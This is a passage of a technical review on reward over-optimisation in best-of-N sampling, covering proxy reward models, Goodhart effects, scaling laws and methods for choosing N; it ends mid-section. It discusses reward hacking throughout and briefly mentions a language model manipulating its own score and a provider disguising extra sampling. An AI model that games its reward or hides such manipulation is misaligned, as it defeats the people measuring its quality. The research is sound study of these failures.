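*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that, as N grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The theorem assumes that candidates come independently from one distribution, that no two answers tie and that the true reward is bounded. It also requires a larger N to shift probability steadily towards higher-scoring answers. Best-of-N meets this condition because going from N₁ to a larger N₂ multiplies an answer's probability by (N₂/N₁) × F^(N₂−N₁), where F is the probability that a random candidate scores no higher than that answer, and this factor rises with F.

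They distinguish four regimes by whether true reward rises or falls with score at the bottom of the ranking and at the top.

| Regime | At the bottom | At the top | True reward as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises | rises | rises |
| Reward hacking | rises | falls | rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | falls | rises | falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | falls | falls | falls |

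The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose the correct answers are exactly those whose reward scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th. Best-of-N is then correct 40% of the time at N = 1, 61% at N = 3, 5% at N = 50 and 63% at N = 1,000, so accuracy rises, falls and then rises again. The proof counts the sign changes of a function that depends on N, but the result it relies on requires the function to be the same for every N.

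Gui and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the true reward under best-of-N changes direction no more often than the response curve does. A response curve with a single peak therefore gives at most one peak in N. This single-peak condition needs to be checked, and it can fail on average even when it holds for every prompt. If half of the prompts peak at N = 4 and the other half at N = 1,000, the average over all prompts may well have two peaks.

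The regimes are also defined as if N could take any value, although it must be a whole number. With q(F) = F × (1 − F), true reward rises at the bottom of the ranking and falls at the top, which puts this case in the reward-hacking regime. But V_N = N/((N + 1)(N + 2)), which is 1/6 for one or two candidates and less for any larger pool. The peak falls between one and two candidates, so selection never improves on a single candidate.

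### Which errors bend the curve downwards

A very high score can come from a good answer with a modest error or a bad answer with a larger one. Which is likelier depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In the example below, half of the answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is good. In the first three columns, good and bad answers have the same error distribution. In the last, the errors are normally distributed but twice as large for bad answers.

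| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom) | Normal errors, larger on bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% | 45% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% | under 0.1% |

With normal errors, an error of 5 is so much rarer than an error of 4 that a score of 5 almost certainly belongs to a good answer. Laplace errors become rarer at a constant rate, so beyond a score of 1, a higher score is no further evidence that the answer is good. The Student-t distribution has heavy tails, meaning its extreme values become rare more slowly than those of any exponential distribution. An error of 20 is then nearly as common as one of 19, so a score of 20 is almost no evidence of quality.

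Gui and colleagues prove that, when true rewards are bounded and errors are independent of quality, the effect of increasing N depends on the error distribution. As N grows without limit, the true reward approaches its maximum under normal errors, levels off below the maximum under Laplace errors, and returns to the reference model's average under heavy-tailed errors. Normal and Laplace errors never cause a decline at any N. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom always caused a decline. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true reward was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

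Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso had reached similar conclusions in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) for answers that score above a rising threshold, without assuming a bounded true reward. If the errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than the true reward, these answers' average true reward falls back to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and the true reward has no upper limit, the answers' average true reward grows without limit.

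If a reward model's errors are independent of answer quality, best-of-N cannot do worse than a single draw, although heavy-tailed errors can erase its benefit. For any given error, a better answer gets a higher score and is more likely to be selected, so selection favours good answers at least slightly at every N. If best-of-16 does worse than a single draw, the reward model's errors must therefore depend on quality.

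The last column of the table shows such a case. As in safety hacking, the proxy's errors vary more for bad answers, so bad answers get almost all of the highest scores. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this problem, selection did worse than random choice. In another failing case, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

When the scores of correct and incorrect answers both follow normal distributions, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* gives a rough estimate of the N at which the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one:

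N ≈ exp((difference in average score)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviation)²))

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If incorrect scores have a standard deviation of 2, the estimated crossover is below 2 candidates. Reducing that standard deviation to 1.25 raises the estimate to about 3,000, more candidates than most developers would ever draw. An early improvement does not rule out a later decline, because best-of-2 beats a single answer whenever the reward model ranks correct above incorrect more than half the time.

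Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Both sets of scores looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. This is only indirect evidence about the errors, because each score combines error and quality. A sample of 16,000 also gives little information about scores that occur less than once in 16,000 texts. They concluded that if errors are light-tailed, the declines in earlier experiments probably came from errors that depend on quality.

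### The experiment that measured the decline

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021) reports an early case. A language model generated many solutions to each school math problem, and a verifier, a model that estimates whether a solution is correct, chose among them. Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall.

Measuring such a curve for human preferences would require many human judgments. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, used the proxies to select among answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, and measured the gold model's scores for the selected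 answers.

The gold score rose and then fell, following

R = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL

Here R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β measures how quickly further selection reduces that rate. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on pools of up to 60,000, and it still fitted well. This makes the formula more convincing than if they had chosen it after seeing all the data.

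The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at d = α/β. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 candidates.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

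The curve is flat near the top. Any N from 64 to about 370 gives at least 98% of the maximum gain, so stopping at 64 instead of continuing to the peak saves more than half the computation with little loss. Past the peak, the gain declines slowly and would reach zero only at about 24 million candidates. If β were larger relative to α, the curve would peak much sooner. With β = 0.5, the maximum comes at 1 nat, or about 6 candidates.

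Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved the proxies, but making four passes over the same data instead of one did not. Gao and colleagues also tried a larger reference model, with 6 billion parameters, which gained less from selection because it started with a higher score. Its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, so the best N was about the same for both reference models in this setting.

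The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" shows how erratic a single prompt can be. These are some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected:

| N | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, described as a swirling cloud | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, described as a structural vulnerability | 0.95 | 0.55 |

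The riddle also exposes a weakness in the method. The gold reward model scored the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge. A proxy trained on the gold model's labels is likely to share its biases, so the experiment can miss any decline that neither model detects. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### Regressional and extremal errors

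Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart effects. They link α to the regressional form, in which selecting for a high score also selects for noise in the score, because noise slows improvement without reversing it. They expect most of β to come from the extremal form, in which a relationship that holds for ordinary answers breaks down for extreme ones. For example, if longer answers are better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to favor length without limit and give its highest scores to answers so long that the extra text adds nothing.

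Best-of-N sampling returns only answers the reference model writes, so the most extreme answers it selects are ones that model rarely produces. An answer scoring in the top 0.1% for its prompt may not closely resemble any in the comparisons used to train the reward model, in which case its score is an extrapolation.

The taxonomy's other two forms are causal and adversarial. In the causal form, a feature correlates with quality only because something else causes both. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length adds length without adding information. In the adversarial form, the language model manipulates the score. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their law might not hold for more capable ones.

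### How reinforcement learning compares

In the same experiment, Gao and colleagues trained the reference model against the same proxies by reinforcement learning. The gold score again rose and fell, but along a different curve:

R = d × (α − β × log d)

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, and more to over-optimize. The KL divergence of best-of-N grows roughly with log N, whereas in reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of the divergence during training has no effect on the gold score or the reward model's score. A limit of 4 nats may suit best-of-N with a given reward model but be far too tight for reinforcement learning with the same one.

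The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, but it then peaked at a higher gold score. Adding a KL penalty to the training had the same effect as stopping it early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

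The two methods differ more when rewards are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward has heavy tails, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. For example, if one answer in a million mistakenly gets a proxy reward of a billion, a policy that returns it once in 1,000 times has an average reward of about a million and a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats. A KL limit would not prevent training from finding that policy. Best-of-64 cannot reach it, because it can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most 64.

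### How preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues showed that more comparisons helped but found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The derivation uses a simple model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random share p of all answers admissible, and the comparisons come from pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt.

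The limit from K has the same form as Mroueh's ceiling. For any t > 0, a policy that moves K nats from the reference model can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. The first term comes from the KL allowance and the second from the spread of the rewards. Minimizing the sum over t gives a limit of σ × √(2K).

The limit from M comes from counting. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, and because rewards are independent, it reveals nothing about any other answer. The best that any method can do is to return the best admissible answer among those 2M, of which there are about 2pM. The highest of that many normal draws is on average no more than

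gain ≤ σ × √(2 × log(1 + 2pM))

Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers achieves the law up to a constant. With M = 300,000 comparisons, this ranks about 775 answers completely, and a policy can then choose the best admissible one within its KL allowance. Even with noisy labels, ranking answers by their share of wins is nearly correct once M is large. Because this method ranks √(2M) answers instead of 2M, the logarithm is about half as large and the gain is smaller by a factor of about √2.

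Under this model, it is reasonable to raise K in step with log(pM). Since K is about log N − 1, the useful number of candidates grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons, and in the construction it grows with the square root of that number. The formula can't be used to calculate N for a real reward model, because nobody knows its p. With M = 300,000, the two limits meet at about 165 candidates if p is 1 in 10,000, and at more than a million if p is 1.

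The model also explains why gains level off better than it explains why answers get worse. Its ideal proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the comparisons, and optimizing a policy more strongly against that estimate eventually stops increasing true reward but does not reduce it. True reward declines only if the proxy overestimates the answers it scores highest, as real reward models can. On the other hand, real reward models generalize to unseen answers, which the assumption of independent rewards rules out.

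To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of Gao and colleagues'. They trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, tried values of N up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold score reached with each proxy. For best-of-N, the table shows R², the share of the variation in these peaks that each formula explains.

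| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

√log M also fitted best for the 1.7B and 4B proxies with exact labels, with R² of 0.989 and 0.972, and its advantage over the other formulas was statistically significant. For every 0.6B proxy, the data did not show whether √log M or log M fitted better. The same was true of the 1.7B proxy with noisy labels when the researchers replaced best-of-N with exponential tilting. The noise changed about a third of the labels.

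These fits firmly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, so returns to preference data diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker, because the two curves look similar over this range.

The design also increased the number of prompts along with the number of comparisons. Every training prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest data set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts, and a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts could see less of it. The fits also cover only the height of the peak, so they don't show whether its location moves with M as the model predicts.

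### Where recent reward models fail

Gui and colleagues tested how often true reward drops as N increases within the range people use. They checked 13 learned reward models on five tasks, using public data from 2024 with 32 answers per prompt from four language models. The tasks covered mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, all with answers that a program can check.

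In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of the ranking had a higher proportion of correct answers than the whole pool. All six exceptions were on the programming benchmark, MBPP+. The table shows the four clearest.

| Reward model | Best N | Loss in correct answers from the best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
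| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

For the last three, a developer would have done better to return the first program the language model wrote. Independent errors cannot make selection worse than a single draw, so these reward models must have systematically overrated some kinds of wrong programs. Gui and colleagues did not establish which features led to the overrating. Large size did not prevent the problem, since the 340-billion-parameter model was among the four. A reward model could also fail on programs from one language model but not on those from another.

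A mistake in the software around a reward model can also cause a decline. Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and scored them with the Tulu-3 8B reward model. When the reward model received the question and answer in the usual format, performance peaked at N = 64 and did not clearly decline afterwards. When it received only the answer, performance peaked at N = 4 and fell 6 points by N = 256. The clear decline disappeared when the researchers kept the chat format but masked the question, so the change of format seems to have caused at least part of the decline. A developer who sees an early peak should therefore check the input format before concluding that the reward model is at fault.

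A pool of 32 answers can reveal only errors common enough to appear in it. If a reward model gives its highest scores to a type of wrong answer that makes up 0.1% of the reference model's output, best-of-32 returns such an answer only 3% of the time, which is easy to mistake for noise. A much larger pool returns one most of the time. So if answer quality is still rising at the largest N a developer has measured, that isn't evidence that it will keep rising at larger N.

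## Choosing N from measurements

To choose the best N, a developer needs some true rewards as well as the reward model's scores, because the average score of the selected answer rises with N whether or not the answers improve. The developer then needs only one stored pool of answers per prompt to estimate how best-of-N would perform at every N up to the size of the pool.

1. Collect prompts like those users will send, and set some aside for a final check.
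2. Draw a pool of M answers to each prompt, at the temperature the system will use. M should be several times the largest N under consideration.
3. Score every answer with the reward model.
4. Obtain true rewards for all of the answers, or for some of them.
5. Estimate the average true reward of best-of-N at each N from the same pools.
6. Choose N, allowing for noise in the estimates and for the cost of each candidate.
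7. Check the choice on the prompts set aside, and measure again after any change of language model, temperature, reward model or input format.

Step 4 usually takes the most work. Unit tests can label a whole pool of programs with almost no effort, but measuring honesty or helpfulness requires human judges or a better stand-in for them. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model as judge, or a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every query, since the calibration happens only once. For WebGPT, OpenAI's researchers trained a second reward model on separate comparisons and used it to grade the answers that the original one selected. Its grades predicted human preferences well up to N = 64. The researchers expected the grades to overestimate quality at larger N, where selection would eventually over-optimize the second model too.

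### Estimating every N from one pool

The subset-average estimator, which OpenAI's researchers described for WebGPT, uses one stored pool of answers to estimate how well best-of-N performs at different values of N. It takes every possible group of N answers from the pool, finds the answer in each group that the reward model scores highest, and averages the true rewards of these winners. Each group has the same distribution as N fresh candidates, so the estimate is unbiased. This uses the answers much more efficiently than repeatedly drawing 64 and grading the winner, which gives only one measurement of best-of-64 per draw and none of best-of-16.

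Nobody has to list the groups, because the weights from the trait audit already give the share of groups that each answer wins. Rank the answers from the lowest proxy score (k = 1) to the highest (k = M), and let r*_k be the true reward of answer k. Then

estimate for N = Σ_k [C(k − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)] × r*_k

Suppose a pool holds five answers with true rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3, ordered from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The middle columns show the weight on each answer.

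| N | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Estimated true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The best choice is N = 2, although the average proxy score keeps rising up to N = 5. The reward model overrates the last answer, and the weight on that answer grows from 20% to 100%.

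The weight on the top-scoring answer is always N/M, so the pool must be much larger than N. The estimate for one prompt is roughly as precise as an average over 2M/N − 1 separate runs of best-of-N. For a pool of 256 answers, that is about 31 runs at N = 16, seven at N = 64 and one at N = 256. Once M is a few times the largest N, the developer will usually gain more from adding prompts than from enlarging the pools.

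Someone who pays for labels can leave much of each pool unlabelled. At N = 16, the top quarter of the reward model's ranking carries 99% of the weight in the best-of-N estimate, and the share is higher at larger N. Labelling that quarter, plus a small random sample to estimate quality at N = 1, is enough to judge whether a large N beats a single answer.

*Whether or Where?* proves that a response curve with a single peak gives at most one peak in N, so the search over N can sometimes stop at the first drop. But noise can produce a false drop, and an average over easy and hard prompts may have several peaks. It is safer to estimate the true reward at every N, separately for each kind of prompt if the results differ.

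### Solving for the best N with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues turn the search into an equation. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, replaces each proxy score with its percentile u and works with the response curve q(u), the average true reward at each percentile. Treating N as continuous and setting the derivative of best-of-N's average true reward to zero gives the condition for the best N, with u running from 0 to 1:

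∫ q(u) × (1 + N × ln u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + N × ln u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/N) and positive above it. At N = 16, this dividing line is the 94th percentile. Raising N moves probability from answers below the line to answers above it, so the equation holds when the answers on the two sides have the same weighted average quality. HedgeTune approximates the integral with a sum over stored answers, finds the root numerically and rounds it. In the earlier example of a reward model that failed only in the top 1% of its ranking, the root is 5.6, which rounds to the best whole number, 6.

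Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy except among the highest scores, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. They then trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, with or without 25% label noise, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the true reward rose and then fell, HedgeTune found the peak. When the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, it was best to leave the reference model's distribution unchanged.

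The experiments gave the algorithm the gold rewards of about ten million answers, so they confirm the equation but don't show how well the algorithm performs with a few hundred human labels. HedgeTune also gives no margin of error. A root can be a minimum instead of a maximum, and there may be more than one root. A developer who has the true rewards that HedgeTune needs can compute subset averages for every N from the same data and see all of this directly. Root-finding is more useful for selection rules with a continuous setting.

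### When each prompt has only one labelled answer

Many companies have logs in which each prompt has one answer and one piece of feedback. Schweisthal and colleagues give the example of a car manufacturer with user feedback on an in-car assistant that runs on another company's model. They use such logs to estimate how best-of-N would perform. This is called off-policy evaluation because the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated.

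The logged answers came from the reference model, so they include too few of the high-scoring answers that selection would return. The standard correction weights each logged answer by its density ratio, which for best-of-N a developer can estimate from the answer's rank, without knowing its probability. The developer samples M more answers to the prompt, scores them and counts how many score below the logged one. If that number is L, and no answer repeats or ties with the logged one, an unbiased estimate of the ratio is

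w_N = N × C(L, N − 1) / C(M, N − 1)

Weighted feedback alone is very noisy, so Schweisthal and colleagues combine it with a model μ̂ that predicts the true reward of any answer. Their doubly robust estimate is the average over logged prompts of

m_N(x) + w_N × (r − μ̂(x, y))

Here r is the recorded feedback on answer y, and m_N(x) is the predicted reward of the best-of-N winner, computed by averaging over subsets of the pool. If the predictions are wrong, so is m_N. The remaining term corrects for this by subtracting the prediction errors measured on logged answers, with the most weight on the kind of answer that selection returns.

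For example, suppose N = 16 and the predictor assigns a 90% chance of success to both the winner and a logged answer at the 95th percentile. The logged answer has a density ratio of 7.4. If that answer is wrong, the prompt contributes 0.9 − 7.4 × 0.9, or −5.8, to the average. A prompt whose logged answer ranks in the middle contributes almost exactly 0.9. Individual contributions vary widely, but their average is unbiased even if the predictor is poor, and a good predictor makes it less noisy.

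Logs become much less informative as N grows, because fewer logged answers rank high enough for best-of-N to be likely to select them. The density ratio formula implies that n logged answers give about as much information as 2n/N answers drawn from best-of-N. For 3,973 prompts, that is about 500 answers at N = 16 and 31 at N = 256. Schweisthal and colleagues measured an effective sample size of about 25 at N = 256 and 10 at N = 512.

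### A rule that falls back to a single answer

Picking the N with the highest estimate repeats the weakness of best-of-N itself, since it favours values of N that luck has overrated. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore compare lower confidence bounds. For each N, they estimate the gain over a single answer and subtract a margin:

lower bound = estimated gain − c × standard error

The rule picks the N with the highest lower bound, or N = 1 if no bound is positive. The constant c has to be large enough for the lower bounds to hold at every N on the list simultaneously. To find it, the researchers multiply each prompt's deviation from the average by random noise and record the largest standardized error at any N. They repeat this 2,000 times and set c to the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

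In this invented example, c is 2.2 and the gains are in percentage points.

| N | Estimated gain | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 64 | 5.0 | 3.0 | −1.6 |

The estimate is highest at N = 64, but the rule selects N = 4, where an improvement is most certain. As the data grows, the probability of choosing an N that does worse than a single answer falls to at most 5%.

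Schweisthal and colleagues tested this on GSM8K's school math problems, with three small language models and two reward models. They stored 512 answers to each of 3,973 problems, revealed whether one random answer per problem was correct, and used the rules to choose N from the powers of 2 from 1 to 256. They repeated this 100 times and tested the chosen N on 1,319 new problems. The table shows the results for the weaker reward model, OASST. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy over a single answer, and "harm" is the share of repetitions in which the chosen N did worse than a single answer.

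| Language model | Gain, always N = 256 | Gain, highest estimate | Harm | Gain, highest lower bound | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.23 | 4.51 | 0% | 3.98 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | −0.09 | 53% | −0.05 | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | −0.82 | 73% | −0.19 | 14% |

For Qwen the best N was 1, so any selection with this reward model lowered accuracy. The cautious rule's median choice was also N = 1. With a good reward model from Skywork, no rule lowered accuracy, but the cautious rule reduced the gain from 22.9 to 20.6 points for Gemma and from 2.9 to 2.2 for Qwen.

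The harm rates of 12% and 14% exceed the intended 5% because the method underestimates its uncertainty at large N. At N = 256, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy only 75% to 90% of the time, and its typical error was 4 to 10 points, larger than many of the possible gains. Adding N = 512 to the list raised the harm rate to 24% for Llama and 33% for Qwen. A developer with a few thousand logged answers should leave such large values off the list.

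An estimate that is poor for measuring accuracy can still be useful for choosing N. The estimate from the predictions alone, without the correction, was so biased that its confidence intervals never contained the true accuracy from N = 4 upwards. But the bias was nearly the same at every N, so it distorted comparisons between values of N much less. With OASST, using this estimate led to better choices of N than using the doubly robust one for Gemma and Llama, but for Qwen it led to a harmful choice every time.

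### What each additional candidate costs

The compute needed for generation and scoring grows in proportion to N. With answers of 500 tokens, best-of-16 generates 8,000 tokens to show the user 500, and runs the reward model 16 times. The benefit grows much more slowly. Going from one candidate to two raises the proxy win rate by 16.7 percentage points, while going from 64 to 65 raises it by 0.02 points.

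If another candidate is worth generating only when it raises the win rate by at least c, the best N is about 1/√c − 1. For a minimum gain of 0.1 percentage points (c = 0.001), a developer should stop at 31 candidates. If the reward model is imperfect, the developer should use measured true reward instead of win rate and pick the N with the highest estimated true reward minus c × N, with c now in units of true reward.

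Generating the candidates in parallel reduces the wait but doesn't remove it. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) explains that a batch finishes only when its longest answer does, and that answer tends to be longer in larger batches. Generating more answers at once also slows each generation step, and when a server is full, some candidates have to wait for others to finish.

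### Stopping early

A fixed N spends as much on a prompt whose third candidate is excellent as on one where every candidate is poor. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat the choice as a Pandora's Box problem, in which someone pays to open boxes with random prizes and may keep the best. If the distribution of scores is known, the optimal rule is to draw until a score passes a threshold τ, at which the average improvement from one more draw equals its cost c:

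average of max(r̂ − τ, 0) = c

This is the rewind-and-repeat procedure with a threshold set by c, the average gain needed to justify another draw. Measured in percentiles, one more draw improves on a best score of u by (1 − u)²/2 on average, so the threshold is 1 − √(2c). Matching the average percentile of best-of-40 requires a threshold at the 95.1st percentile, which takes 20.5 draws on average, 48.75% fewer than 40. The reduction approaches one half as N grows.

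The threshold rule also depends less on the top of the ranking, because it multiplies the base model's probability of every answer above the threshold by the same factor. If the reward model overrates the answers in the top 1% of scores, the threshold rule returns one of them 20.5% of the time, compared with 33% for best-of-40.

In practice the distribution of scores is unknown and differs between prompts. Kalayci and colleagues estimate its upper tail from the scores seen so far and stop sampling when the best score passes an optimistic estimate of the threshold. In tests with four language models, two reward models and 200 prompts, this rule matched the quality of fixed N with 15% to 35% fewer candidates, and the reduction was largest when the quality target was strict. *BEACON* (2025) describes a Bayesian version that needs no additional training and stops sooner when a prompt's scores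 vary less.

These savings depend on generating candidates one at a time, so the user may have to wait for 20 answers. Generating them in batches is a compromise. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes a loop that draws a small batch, stops if the best answer so far passes an acceptability threshold, and otherwise draws another batch.

Jacobson and colleagues allow at most two batches. If the best score in the opening batch is at percentile u, a further batch of N₂ candidates raises it on average by

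N₂/(N₂ + 1) − u + u^(N₂+1)/(N₂ + 1)

Drawing 16 more candidates gives an expected gain of 5.1 percentile points if the best so far is at the 90th percentile, and 0.08 points if it is at the 99th. The system draws another batch only if this gain outweighs the predicted computation and waiting time. It predicts the wait from the time the first batch took, so it needs no information about how busy the server is.

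In simulations with 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set, the method matched best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer candidates when there was no penalty for waiting. It would have saved 25.0% with exact percentiles for each score, so estimating them from a small batch lost most of the possible saving. When waiting was heavily penalized and response time didn't depend on batch size, the saving was close to zero because a single large batch was about as good. When waiting was heavily penalized and response time grew in proportion to batch size, the method reduced the combined penalty for candidates and waiting by 28.2%, compared with 9.9% for a version that ignored the measured delay. These latency figures are optimistic because the simulation assumed that one batch's delay predicted the next one's exactly, and the researchers did not test a live server.

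Kalayci et al. and Jacobson et al. both measured quality with the same reward model that selected the answers. They show that early stopping reaches the same proxy reward with less compute, but not that it gives users equally good answers. A developer can test this with little compute on stored pools of answers that have true rewards. The developer shuffles each pool, applies the stopping rule in the shuffled order, records the true reward of the returned answer, and repeats with new orders.

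Another approach is to estimate a question's difficulty and set N accordingly. If each candidate succeeds with probability p, a 90% chance of at least one success requires 4 candidates at p = 50% and 45 at p = 5%. The estimate of p has to be realistic, because a system that mistakes a 5% question for a 50% one and stops at 4 candidates finds a good answer only 19% of the time. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) tested this approach with a process reward model, which scores partial solutions. The raw estimates fell in such a narrow range that they were not useful for setting N. After calibration, developers could trade accuracy against computation smoothly by adjusting one threshold.

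Adaptive N also makes billing harder to check, because a company that pays a provider per token cannot easily see when sampling should have stopped. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a provider can generate further candidates after the stopping point and reorder them so that the reported sequence still appears to follow the stopping rule. Reliably auditing best-of-N with a score threshold remains an open problem.

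### Dropping weak candidates mid-generation

A system can also save tokens by abandoning candidates before they are complete. Speculative Rejection scores unfinished answers with the reward model and stops generating the low-scoring ones. *SDR* (2026) applies a similar idea to radiology reports, dropping the weakest candidates after each sentence until only one is left.

Suppose a system starts 16 candidates and drops the lower-scoring half after each fifth of the answer. It generates 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 fifths, or 6.2 full answers instead of 16, which saves 61% of the tokens. Scoring takes more calls to the reward model, with 30 partial answers to score instead of 16 complete ones.

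Speculative Rejection can lose a good answer that starts badly because, as *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (2026) points out, it discards rejected candidates permanently. For example, an answer that opens by questioning a false premise may score poorly until it explains why the premise is false. A reward model trained on complete answers may also misjudge fragments, and its bias toward a confident tone or an opening compliment has more influence when it can score only the opening.

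Developers can measure this loss on stored pools too. They cut each stored answer at the planned checkpoints, score the fragments and count how often the system would have dropped the candidate that best-of-N selects. They should also compare that candidate's true reward with that of the answer the system would have returned instead, because dropping the highest-scoring candidate does no harm if the reward model overrated it.

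## Changing the selection rule to withstand reward errors

In best-of-N sampling, a larger N makes the pool more likely to contain an excellent answer, but it also pushes the choice further into the highest scores, where a reward model's errors do the most damage. Under this rule, the only way to limit the damage is to draw fewer candidates. Several newer rules set the strength of selection separately from N, so developers can increase N without taking on more risk. Other methods keep the best-of-N rule and correct the scores.

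### Choosing at random from the top scores

Suppose 1 in 200 of the reference model's answers has a flaw that the reward model mistakes for excellence, so these answers always outscore the others. Best-of-N returns a flawed answer whenever the pool contains one. Sriraman and Block propose a rule that stops this from getting worse as N grows:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Keep the N/M candidates with the highest scores, rounding up and breaking ties at random.
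3. Return one of these at random.

The table compares best-of-N with a choice from the top eighth (M = 8).

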